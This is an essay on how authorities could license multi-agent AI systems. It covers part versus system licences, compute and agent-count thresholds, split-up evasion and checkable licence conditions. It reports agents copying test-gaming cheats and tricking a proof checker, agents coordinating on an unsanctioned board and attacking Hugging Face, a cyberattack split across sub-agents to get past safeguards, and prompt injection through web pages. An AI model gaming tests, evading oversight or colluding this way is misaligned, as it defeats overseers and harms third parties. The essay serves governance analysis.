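Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade getting round the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Agents counted as honest if they submitted correct code that failed or reported the faulty test, and as cheating if they wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test required. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated.

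Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted. The record automatically labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw cheating code labelled as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

In another experiment, Vaid planted the record and varied only the number of accepted cheats in it. The share of agents running the main model that cheated rose from 44 per cent with no accepted cheats to 96 per cent with one. The 44 per cent was largely due to a sentence in the instructions telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated. The scaffold had therefore made the model much less reliable before any teammate misbehaved.

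Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' code, and planted one cheater in each network. No label marked any code as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On a second problem, however, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

Tests of single agents for a model licence would have shown the 7 per cent but not the 94 per cent, although the model was the same in both cases. Adding a good checker didn't solve the problem either. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. The reviewer's performance would justify a part licence, but the system would still have failed.

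The choice of model also mattered a good deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This somewhat supports concentrating on models, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a rival did. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The percentages probably won't transfer to other kinds of work, but a regulator only needs to know that such a large change is possible without changing the model.

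Groups can also be safer than their members. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems. One agent found a way to trick the proof checker, and the trick spread through a shared library and private messages. Other agents then examined the suspicious proofs, warned their colleagues, filed complaints and suggested repairs, but Vaid points out that they had no means of stopping the spread. If the system had let these agents quarantine proofs, the group might have caught a fault that would go unnoticed in a lone agent. An authority that judges parts in isolation could therefore also wrongly refuse a part that is safe in the system where it would run.

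In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another, but they fetched software from a shared package repository. Redwood Research's investigation found that some agents noticed others while trying to use the repository to cheat on their tasks. About 1,200 agents went on to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. A separate review of an agent or of the repository might have found nothing wrong, because the danger came from the agents' shared access to the repository.

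Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, lists this breach as one of three prominent cases where the number of agents mattered. In another, a hacking group split a cyberattack into pieces and gave each to a different sub-agent. This got it past safeguards that might have stopped the attack if it had not been split up.

### The case for licensing models alone

The main objection to this is that the base model still limits what any system can do, so no scaffold can turn a weak model into an expert hacker. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the best-known demonstrations of system-level gains, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. If dangerous systems need dangerous models, an authority can license a handful of model developers without also licensing thousands of integrators.

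American policy in 2026 has largely followed this logic. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the Trump administration applied export controls in June to two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos, and forced their withdrawal from public access. A voluntary framework for developers of the most capable general-purpose models followed in August. Neither measure targeted companies that assemble systems.

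Goemans and colleagues reply that as cheap and open models improve, more people can build dangerous systems with the right scaffold, even if the best systems still need the best models. They want rules for systems to complement rules for models, and they expect each additional rule for models to achieve less over time.

There is a further reply, which I find more convincing for ordinary services.

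The harm in the password example depends on access and takes very little skill, since even a mediocre model can leak a password if it can read one and send email. Limiting a model's abilities therefore protects well against a system that designs a weapon, but poorly against one that mishandles a customer's data or money.

Licensing models alone also relies on developers to foresee what others will build. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines companies that modify someone else's model, by training it further or adding a scaffold. Such a company can raise the risk by making the model more capable or weakening its safety features, which can make rules for the original developer ineffective. The original developer can't predict every modification, and the company modifying the model may not know enough about it to judge the result.

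Even so, Williams and colleagues would first require the original developers to reduce the risk from later modifications, for example by restricting which changes customers can make. They would regulate downstream companies directly only later, and only those that could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Downstream companies are numerous and varied, and many are small, so requiring all of them to have a licence could do a lot of damage to useful products. The case for licensing models first is therefore sound, but it doesn't justify licensing only models.

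### Microsoft's proposal

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) divides the AI industry into layers and proposes different rules for each. Companies would need a licence to develop or deploy a highly capable model, and data centres would need one to test or run it. Applications, the products that people use, would mostly stay under existing law. A bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages, for example, would still have to obey the law against discrimination.

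To get a model licence, a developer would have to tell the authority in advance about large training runs, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, and have its own staff and outside experts test it before release. The developer could then deploy the model for permitted uses in a licensed data centre, and would have to keep monitoring it.

The operator of a data centre would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture. It would then share information about threats and, in sensitive cases, establish who was using the model. It might also report any customer whose use of computing power looked like a large training run. The two licences would support each other because a developer would have to use a licensed data centre, and the data centre's operator could help the authority find unlicensed developers.

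Microsoft's proposal makes one large exception to its treatment of applications. It covers both the parts and the whole of an AI system that controls critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid or a water supply. The system would need a "safety brake" that lets people disengage it. Operators would have to test the whole system, each of its components, and the model in the context of the particular product. The system could run only in a licensed data centre, whose operator would be able to intervene if the application's brake failed.

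Under the scheme, nobody would have to approve an assembled system outside that class. Yet Microsoft itself observes that the effects on people can often be identified and tested only at the application level. Sector regulators, such as those for medicines and aircraft, would fill some of the gap, but software maintenance has no such regulator.

### ControlAI's proposal

ControlAI is a non-profit organisation concerned with the security risks of advanced AI. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* sets out three licences:

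- a training licence for developers whose training runs exceed a compute threshold (10^25 FLOP), who must present plans for reducing risk and shutting the system down;
- a compute licence for cloud providers and data centres above a certain capacity (10^17 FLOP/s), which must track their hardware and identify their customers;
- an application licence for companies that build applications on a licensed model.

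The application licence is the main difference from Microsoft's scheme. It is meant to keep modified models within the rules, particularly when a modification makes them more capable. An application that does not significantly upgrade a model's capabilities would get automatic approval, which should spare most integrators a long review.

The American edition of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* is stricter. Applicants would have to declare the model's intended purposes and sectors. Only submissions that were also substantially similar to existing licences would be approved automatically, and applicants would still need any approval their sector requires. This is meant to stop a company from building a dangerous general-purpose model and seeking permission for only one narrow use.

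ControlAI would also ban certain capabilities, even in systems below the thresholds. It would ban access to external systems, including authorised access, if the regulator considers the extent of that access unsafe by design. It would also ban AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. Read literally, the second ban would prevent the code-maintenance service from working for any customer whose software includes AI.

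### What the two schemes miss in the example

The code-maintenance service would largely fall outside both schemes. Both of its models are below ControlAI's compute threshold, so neither developer would need a training licence. The integrator wouldn't need an application licence either, because that licence applies only to products built on a licensed model. Microsoft didn't specify its threshold, but it wanted to cover only a small number of frontier models, which probably wouldn't include these two.

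| Part of the service | Microsoft | ControlAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two models | Probably no licence, as neither is at the frontier | No training licence, as both are below the threshold |
| The rented data centre | Licence only if it tests or runs highly capable models, or systems that control critical infrastructure | Compute licence if it is large enough |
| Coordinating program, scaffold and four tools | Existing law | No licence of their own |
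| The assembled service | Existing law, unless it controls critical infrastructure | No application licence, but the bans apply |

Suppose the company switches to two larger models that both need a licence. Under Microsoft's scheme, the authority would examine each model and the data centre, but still not the coordinating program, the scaffold, the tools or the way they fit together. The company could connect the agent that reads passwords to the agent that sends email without anyone's permission.

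If the customers ran power grids, the answer would depend on whether a service that updates a grid's software "controls" the grid, which Microsoft's proposal doesn't make clear. A strict reading would exclude the service, even though a bad update could cut off the power just as a bad command could.

Under ControlAI's scheme, the company would now need an application licence, so the authority would at least know about the service. But adding an email tool gives the service more access without making it noticeably more capable, and the general version of the scheme could approve the change automatically. The American version might catch the change if officials decided the new service was no longer substantially similar to the old one. The ban on unsafe external access would let the regulator act once it knew of the problem, but it doesn't guarantee a review beforehand.

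Vaid's results suggest the same weakness. An integrator could add a shared record that makes agents far more likely to cheat, and a capability test might show no change. ControlAI doesn't define "significant upgrade", so it is also unclear whether going from 200 agents to 20,000 would count as one.

Officials could address this by withholding automatic approval whenever an application gains significant new access to data, money or outside systems, or its agents gain a new way to communicate. The integrator would have to declare these changes so that officials could concentrate on them. Under this rule, the email tool would not have received automatic approval, and companies that only change a product's look would face very little extra burden.

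### Dividing the work between licences

A licence for the whole system alone would close most of these gaps, but it would waste effort on examining the same components repeatedly. Suppose, hypothetically, that 300 services each have eight components, drawn from the same 40. Examining every component afresh for each service would take 2,400 examinations. With part licences, the authority would need only 40, plus 300 reviews of how the parts fit together. Reviewing a combination may be harder than reviewing a part, but the saving grows with every service that uses the same components.

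The two kinds of licence also require different knowledge. A model's developer knows how it trained the model and what the model can do in tests. The integrator knows which tools the agents have, whose data they can read and what happens when they fail. Each can reasonably answer for its own part of the evidence but would need help to complete the other's application.

For dangerous systems, an authority should therefore license both the parts and the whole system, and limit the system review to what the part licences can't cover: whether the assumptions hold, what the parts can do together and how the agents behave as a group. If almost all the danger comes from the model, as with one that could help a novice make a biological weapon, the part licence matters most and has to come first. If the danger comes from what the system can access, as it would in the hospital version of the code-maintenance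 service, the system licence matters most and the models may not need licences.

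## Deciding what counts as one system and which tier it falls in

A law that sets a threshold must also specify what to add up. Suppose a law required a licence for any system with more than 1,000 agents, and the imaginary code-maintenance company opened in ten countries with 200 agents in each. The company could report ten systems of 200 agents or one system of 2,000, and would need a licence only in the second case. Similarly, its two models took 6×10^24 FLOP each to train, so they exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 only if the law adds them together.

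A regulator could treat as one system whatever a company sells as one product, whatever one operator runs, everything that contributed to an output, or all the components that exchange messages. These tests set different boundaries for the same service, and some are much easier to evade than others.

### The product test in EU law

The EU's AI Act doesn't define "agent". It regulates AI systems, which it defines broadly as machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs that can affect the world. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent meets every part of this definition. The Act separately regulates general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

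A model's duties depend mainly on its training compute, though the European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, and the model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in that choice. A system's heaviest duties depend on what people use it for. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, while one that summarises meeting notes may use the same technology but only have to meet transparency rules. In March 2026 the European Parliament and the Council both wanted most of the high-risk duties to start in December 2027. Suppliers of external tools fall almost entirely outside both categories.

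Nannini and colleagues ask how the Act would count a coordinator with three sub-agents, one to retrieve information, one to write code and one to draft emails. The provider would have four AI systems if it put the sub-agents on the market independently, and one if they worked only as internal components. The count determines whether a high-risk product needs one formal assessment or several, and whether each sub-agent has to meet the Act's requirements by itself.

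The code-maintenance service would be one system under this test, because nobody can buy its specialists separately. If the company started to sell its code reviewer as a product, it would have two systems, although the software and the danger would be the same. It could also sell the coordinator and all the specialists separately and leave each customer to connect them. An assessor would then examine each product alone, and nobody would check whether an agent that reads passwords could reach one that sends email.

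The product test is familiar and easy to apply, since a company knows what it sells. Its other weakness is that some large systems are never sold, so a licensing law would need to cover use as well as sale. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The AI Act does apply to internal systems, with narrow exceptions, but Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that nobody has worked out in much detail what the Act's duties mean for them.

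### One operator, and the trouble with counting agents

Under an operator test, everything that one person or company runs would be one system. This would appeal to a licensing authority because it identifies somebody who can apply for the licence.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of counting AI systems with a hypothetical case set in 2030. Someone lets a Claude agent speed up a slow home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on a GPT model, and works with a cluster of small Qwen agents and the Alexa that manages the house. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved one of the routes. The number of AI actors is unclear,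 since the Claude agent and its copies alone could count as one agent or eighteen. It is also hard to name a single operator, because the software came from at least five suppliers.

Arbel and colleagues separate "thin" identity, which links each action by an AI to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which distinguishes AI agents from one another as actors with stable goals of their own. Licensing depends mainly on thin identity, because a licence needs a holder. Thick identity becomes important if the law counts agents or tries to influence them directly through rewards and penalties.

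Their solution to both is the A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI agents run. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried a digital certificate, so an authority could treat everything that acts under one certificate as one system. Arbel and colleagues expect sensible boundaries to form by themselves, because agents in charge of an A-corp's money and computing power would share control only with agents whose goals matched their own, and badly organised A-corps would run out of resources. No experience yet exists to test their prediction about how future agents will respond to incentives. An owner could set up twenty A-corps instead of one, so the authority would still need a rule for adding them together.

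### Counting everything behind an output

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, would ignore company boundaries and count computing. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, which accompany Aguirre's essay of the same name, define the "compute causal graph" of an output. It contains every digital computation whose result, if it had been different, could have changed that output. For a change that the code-maintenance service makes to a customer's program, the count would go like this:

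1. Count the computing that the models used to produce the change.
2. Add the training of each model involved, including fine-tuning (further training on specialised data) and the preparation of the data.
3. If any of the input or training data came from another AI model, repeat the process for that model.
4. Stop wherever a human has significantly changed the material.

If it is unclear whether an earlier computation made a difference, that computation counts. Trial models that a developer trains and then discards based on human judgement do not count.

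When both of the company's models contribute to a change, the total is 1.2×10^25 FLOP plus a little for running them. If the second model had learned from text that the first one wrote, the second would reach 1.2×10^25 FLOP by itself. The service's total would stay the same because the graph contains each computation only once. Splitting the company in two wouldn't change the total either.

The third step causes trouble because the customer's repositories probably contain code that another company's model wrote. If a specialist reads one such file that no human has significantly changed, and the model that wrote it took 10^26 FLOP to train, the total for the service rises more than ninefold, even though the service is no more dangerous than before. This will happen more often as AI writes more of the world's code. An authority could avoid it by counting only the models that run inside the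 system and the models whose output trained them, leaving out the ordinary material they work on.

An integrator may also be unable to add up the training compute of a system's components. Laboratories usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report of remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. Developers would have to give the figures to the authority, which could add them up without revealing them to customers or rivals.

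### Following the connections

The authority could instead treat all components that exchange messages or instructions as one system. This test fits the evidence on group behaviour better than the others do. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheating from neighbours whose code they could see, and it would have made no difference if each agent had belonged to a different company.

Taken literally, though, the test would soon put most of the industry into one system. Imagine 1,000 services, each linked to two others on average, with the links placed at random. In a large random network of this kind, the share S of services in the biggest connected group is the solution of

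S = 1 − e^(−2S),

which is about 0.8. Some 800 services would therefore count as a single system, although most of their operators would never have heard of each other. Real links aren't random, but protocols such as A2A exist to make them easy to add.

A narrower rule would count only strong links, where one component can give another instructions, change its memory or use its passwords. A request to a weather service would not count, but a shared data store would.

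The map also has to show the connections that exist, which may differ from those the designer intended. In the case of the Hugging Face breach, a license application based on OpenAI's design would have described isolated agents and missed their message board.

| Test | What it includes in the code-maintenance service | How a company could avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One product | All 200 agents and eight components, as long as the company sells them together | Sell the parts separately |
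| One operator | The coordinating program, the scaffold and the agents, but perhaps not models or tools that suppliers run on their own servers | Use affiliates or contractors |
| Causal contribution | The training of both models, and of any model whose output the agents read | Difficult to avoid, but also difficult to calculate |
| Interaction graph | Everything above that exchanges messages, plus the customers' own agents if they are connected | Conceal a link |

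A reasonable definition would combine these approaches and treat a system as the connected components that one operator controls, plus any outside component that regularly takes the operator's instructions or shares the system's memory. For compute thresholds, the authority could add up the compute used to train every model in the system and any models they learned from. The ten national services would count as one system if they shared a coordinator or a store, and otherwise as ten. A flaw in the model they all use could still affect all ten at once, but a licence for that model can deal with this risk.

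### Training compute as a first filter

Once the authority has decided what counts as one system, it can assign that system to a tier. Most thresholds so far, including the EU's, use training compute. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, which became law later that year, uses the same figure.

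Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues explain the appeal of a compute threshold in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. A developer can estimate the compute before training begins, so the authority knows in advance who needs a development licence, and officials can verify the figure afterwards. Training above the threshold also costs millions of dollars, so the requirement leaves out small companies and university researchers. But Pistillo and colleagues would use the threshold only as a filter to select models for closer review, and would update it regularly.

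There is now good evidence that 10^26 FLOP is too high even for a filter. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, and many took considerably less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. A forum user, backslashN (2026), noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that Kaplan's compute figures include the later stages of training, and a reply there suggested that Anthropic's largest models probably exceed 10^26.

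McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP by itself can miss capable models, and blamed that threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June 2026, IT之家 reports. McCandlish expects this lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

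Kaplan was responding to a different proposal, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories pause at agreed levels of pretraining loss. This loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. Using loss avoids the problem of improving algorithms, because it measures a result of the training instead of its size. However, it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

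That omission turns out to be large. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to the more capable o3. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers to use more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score.

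### Computing that a system uses after training

The thresholds in force do not count the computing a model uses after training. Ansari found this gap in the EU Act, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging rules, and lists four ways to build a highly capable system while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse components of existing models, expand a model it already has, or use more computing power when the model runs. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or makes repeated attempts. This hundredfold difference is hypothetical, not measured, but Goemans and colleagues' examples of inference gains point in the same direction.

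ControlAI's compute licence would cover some of this, because it applies to all data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s, whatever they are used for. That is roughly the peak speed of 100 Nvidia H100 chips. The following two rough calculations of what such a data centre could do assume that its chips achieve 30 per cent of their peak speed, or 3×10^16 FLOP/s.

- **Training.** A model at ControlAI's other threshold takes 10^25 FLOP. At 3×10^16 FLOP/s, training would take 3.3×10^8 seconds, or more than ten years.
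- **Running agents.** Suppose the model uses 100 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) for each token, a short piece of text. At 2 FLOP per parameter, a token takes 2×10^11 FLOP. An agent that produces 50 tokens a second needs 10^13 FLOP/s, so the data centre could run 3,000 agents.

A data centre that is far too slow for training a large model could therefore run fifteen copies of the code-maintenance service at once. The figure of 3,000 agents is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Chips often achieve less than 30 per cent of their peak speed when they generate text, and agents also have to read long prompts, both of which would reduce the number. It would be higher if agents spent much of their time waiting for tools. On the same assumptions, Anthropic's 30,000 internal agents would need about 10^18 FLOP/s.

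Running a system can also take as much computing as training a model. If the company expanded to 20,000 agents, a year of continuous work would take about 6.3×10^24 FLOP, slightly more than training either of its models took. A rule based only on training compute would treat that service the same as one with 20 agents.

The capacity of a data centre is still a poor guide to the risk of any one system. Three thousand agents might be one large system or 3,000 unrelated chatbots with different owners. Aguirre's accounting is more exact because it uses the rate of computing behind a particular series of outputs. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes reports to a regulator above 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP/s, and hard caps of 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s. The reports would rely on good-faith estimates at first and on cryptographic records later. The cap on total FLOP applies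 to all the computing behind an output, so eleven models trained separately with 10^26 FLOP each would exceed it if they worked together. The cap on FLOP/s would allow roughly three million agents of the kind in the calculation, so it would stop only extreme systems and would not sort ordinary ones into tiers.

### Capability and autonomy

Aguirre concedes that compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. Testing what a system can do removes the first proxy. Such testing also works for an assembled system, provided the testers give it the tools, memory and number of agents it will have in use. Kaplan would rather combine several measures than rely on one threshold, and IT之家 lists capability benchmarks, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research.

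A model can't be tested before it exists, so for a development licence the authority has to rely on planned compute and the results of earlier models. It can move the system to a different tier once tests are possible. But Kaplan warns that models increasingly recognise evaluations, which makes it harder to tell from test results how they would behave in real use. A company whose duties depend on a score also has a reason not to look very hard for abilities that would raise the score.

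Aguirre's proposed tiers combine compute with three properties. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. It has strong generality if it can do a wide range of tasks for which nobody specifically trained it, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. The requirements in Keep the Future Human rise with the number of properties:

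| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Depends on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing limited risk, plus features such as a permanent off switch |
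| RT-4 | Also above 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP/s | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The code-maintenance service is strongly autonomous and, by the standards of late 2026, probably matches human experts at programming. Its models are general, since they can write essays and plan holidays as well as fix code, but the service does one kind of work. An official who assessed the models would put the service in RT-3, and one who assessed the service as a whole would put it in RT-2, so the tier again depends on where the official draws the system's boundary. Either tier looks too strict for a service whose mistakes the customer can usually reverse.

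The tiers are also dated. Aguirre lists GPT-4 among systems without strong autonomy and gives o3 as an example of strong intelligence. Many ordinary agents now have all three properties, and a top tier that includes most of the market doesn't help an authority decide where to send its inspectors.

A finer scale for autonomy would help. Anthropic grades its own research work from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI does the work alone. By August 2026 Claude had reached AL4 for 26 per cent of the work Anthropic measured, meaning that it completed most of a task from a brief instruction, under human oversight. As Business Today explains, the scale measures how much of the company's work AI does, so the same model can be at AL4 in one task and much lower in another. A regulator using such a scale would have to grade each use of a system, and a customer who switched off the human approval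 step could move the system up a tier without changing any software.

### The number of agents

A limit on the number of agents is easy to understand, but the count is easy to manipulate. An integrator could combine ten specialists into one agent that does their jobs in turn, or report seventeen copies as a single agent. The total over a year is of little use, because a thousand agents in separate sandboxes, like iFood's, can't copy each other's bad habits the way Vaid's connected agents did.

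If the law uses a number at all, it should be the largest number of connected agents that run at the same time, counting each running copy separately. The authority can check the reported number against computing use. If a company reports 100 agents but uses 3×10^16 FLOP/s, either its agents each use an unusually large amount of computing or it left about 2,900 agents out of its report.

The number of agents is also a weak measure of harm, since two were enough to leak the password in the earlier example. It is better suited to deciding which systems need group tests than to setting the whole tier. It would be sensible for the authority to first use training and running compute to find the systems worth examining, and then set the tier from tested capability, autonomy and access to things that matter, such as hospitals' computers or customers' money.

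### Splitting a system to stay below the line

Suppose the law said that a company needs a licence if it runs more than 1,000 agents, or if the models in its service took more than 10^25 FLOP to train in total. The code-maintenance company grows to 20,000 agents and would rather not apply. It sets up 50 affiliates, which are companies under the same ownership or control. Half of them run 800 agents each on the first model, and the other half run none but hold contracts with customers. Actually, the second model has to go somewhere too, so the company gives it to another 

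affiliate, which uses it to run the coordinator. No company now has more than 800 agents, or more than 6×10^24 FLOP of training behind its model, so none of them needs a licence. The agents exchange exactly the same messages as before.

The usual response is an aggregation rule, which specifies when the authority should add separate things together. The simplest rule adds up everything under common control. California's SB 53 does this with revenue, counting a developer as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in the previous year. Applying the rule to agents would bring the total back to 20,000. But it could also combine unrelated services, because a conglomerate might own a dozen small AI services that have no connection to each other.

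American air pollution law offers a way around that problem. Regulators generally treat several facilities as one source if they are under common control, belong to the same industry and are on adjacent sites. For AI, a strong link in the interaction graph could replace the requirement for adjacent sites. The 50 affiliates would still count as one system, but the conglomerate's unconnected services would not.

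A common-control test doesn't cover independent companies. The integrator could avoid it by closing its affiliates and paying an outside contractor to run the specialists, so the boundary should also include outside components that regularly take the operator's instructions. A contractor that works for ten integrators would then belong to ten systems, but it shouldn't have to apply ten times. A single part licence could cover its side of the work.

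Companies can also divide the training of a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a new provider if the modification uses more than one-third as much compute as the original training. Nannini and colleagues note that the guidelines aren't binding and that critics think the threshold covers both too much and too little. For a model that took 6×10^24 FLOP to train, the threshold is 2×10^24. If three affiliates each added 1.8×10^24 in turn, and the regulator compared each step separately with the original, no step would exceed the threshold, but the finished model would have taken 1.14×10^25 FLOP.

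California's vetoed SB 1047 set a separate threshold for modified models. As Pistillo and colleagues record, the final version of the bill would have covered a model made by fine-tuning an already covered model with at least 3×10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million. That would have covered a large modification by one company, but a series of smaller ones could have stayed below the threshold. Aguirre's accounting is safer here because each new version's total includes all the compute that went into the previous one.

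Data centres raise the same problem. Twenty data centres with a capacity of 9×10^16 FLOP/s each would individually fall below ControlAI's threshold. A developer who could link them efficiently could train a 10^25 FLOP model in about seven months at 30 per cent utilisation. ControlAI would require licensed data centres to identify their customers, but these twenty would have no licence. The authority would need a second rule requiring any customer who rents more than a certain total amount of computing to report it, wherever the chips are.

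A law can also forbid splitting a system to avoid licensing requirements. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and breaking up a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. A similar ban would help against blatant cases, but officials would have to prove intent, and companies also form affiliates for ordinary reasons such as tax or data protection. The law should rely mainly on aggregation rules based on control and connections, because they don't depend on motive.

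The integrator should have to report the total, because a small supplier may not know that its agent is one of 20,000. Integrators with borderline systems also need some certainty. Before they build, an authority could let them submit a map of the planned system and get a binding answer on whether it counts as one system and which tier it would be in.

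## Writing conditions on architecture, scale and communication

Once an authority has defined the system and assigned it a tier, it must write the licence conditions. "The agents must communicate safely" is a poor condition because an inspector can't tell whether the company has met it. "No agent that can read customers' code may send email" is much better because the inspector can check the permission settings and have such an agent try to send one. A useful condition has a defined subject, a number or a list, and a fixed consequence if the company breaches it.

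### Architecture

The simplest architectural condition is a parts list. For the code-maintenance service, it would name the eight components, their versions, and the standing instructions that the scaffold gives each kind of agent. The instructions belong on the list because they can affect results more than the layout of the whole network does. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) describes groups of agents that searched a grid for high payoffs and shared what they found. One sentence of instruction about how to begin changed the group's payoff more than three times as much as the full range of layouts did. All the agents ran on the same open model, so the ratio may differ in other systems.

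An MCP server can add tools during a conversation, so the licence should require the host to withhold new tools from the model until the integrator has declared them.

The licence should also require privileges to be divided among agents. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues) argues for building systems from agents with limits on what they can see, do and spend. In its example, no agent in a company's assistant should have private data, untrusted web content and unrestricted outside communication at the same time. An agent with all three could read a malicious web page, follow the instructions hidden in it and send the private data to a stranger.

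Hyland and colleagues propose specifying, for every agent, which inputs it accepts, what it returns, which tools and data it can use, and how others can verify its output. Most of this could be written directly into a licence. They also distinguish hard bounds, such as a permission system or a fixed computing budget, from soft ones, such as a penalty that discourages certain actions. Hard bounds suit a licence better because an inspector can check a permission directly, whereas checking the effect of a penalty requires watching how the agent behaves. Their position paper contains no experiments, and they accept that a bounded system gets less general capability from the same amount of computing.

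The coordinator needs limits too. Hyland and colleagues point out that if it can see all the information and use all the tools, the system again depends on one all-powerful agent. They suggest coordinators with narrow mandates, or several that check each other. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) proposes separating planning, execution and evaluation, which most frameworks let one agent do together. Ruan's foundation promotes a blockchain product based on this idea and offers a worked design, not test results. Still, a rule that no agent may approve a change it wrote would impose very little burden.

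A licence can easily require human approval, but it is hard to ensure that the review is done well. Suppose the service changes 2,000 repositories a day and a careful review takes five minutes. Reviewing every change would take 167 hours a day, or the work of about 21 people. The company would be tempted to let them approve changes unread. If the condition covers only code that handles logins, payments or personal data, and 5 per cent of changes affect such code, review would take a little over eight hours a day. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a highly capable system may overwhelm or manipulate its human reviewers. Limiting each reviewer to 12 decisions an hour would help prevent overload but would do little to prevent manipulation.

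The last architectural condition concerns agents that create or modify other agents. An agent without email access could get around that limit by starting a new agent that has it. The licence could therefore require that only a fixed program can start agents, that each new agent gets only the permissions listed for its type, and that agents cannot edit one another's instructions, memory or tools.

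### Scale

The licence needs to limit how quickly new agents start, as well as how many can be connected. If each agent could start one copy every ten minutes, 200 agents would become 12,800 within an hour, long before a daily report could alert anyone. Even with a firm ceiling of 200, an unusual number of starts is a useful warning, because it may mean that agents are crashing or something is deliberately replacing them.

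The authority can derive computing limits from the earlier estimate that a working agent uses about 10^13 FLOP/s. Two hundred agents working all day would use 1.7×10^20 FLOP, so a daily limit of 2×10^20 FLOP would leave a margin of about 16 per cent. A limit of 10^17 FLOP per repository would allow an agent a little under three hours of continuous work. In practice, the authority should base the figures on trial measurements, because the estimate is rough.

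A computing limit restricts some agents far more than others. Hyland and colleagues compare a chess program that looks up stored positions with one that searches ahead. More computing during the game improves only the second. Similarly, a computing limit on each task would hold back an agent that looks for new security flaws by trial and error, but would hardly affect one that already has a list of stolen passwords.

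The authority could also meter a system's computing. Keep the Future Human describes chips that would perform a licensed amount of computation and then need new permission to continue. If each allowance were small enough, the authority could stop a system by withholding the next one.

### Communication

The licence should define a link as any route by which one agent's output can reach another agent, including a shared file. It can then list the permitted links, or describe them by type ("any specialist may write to the coordinator"), and treat any other link as a breach.

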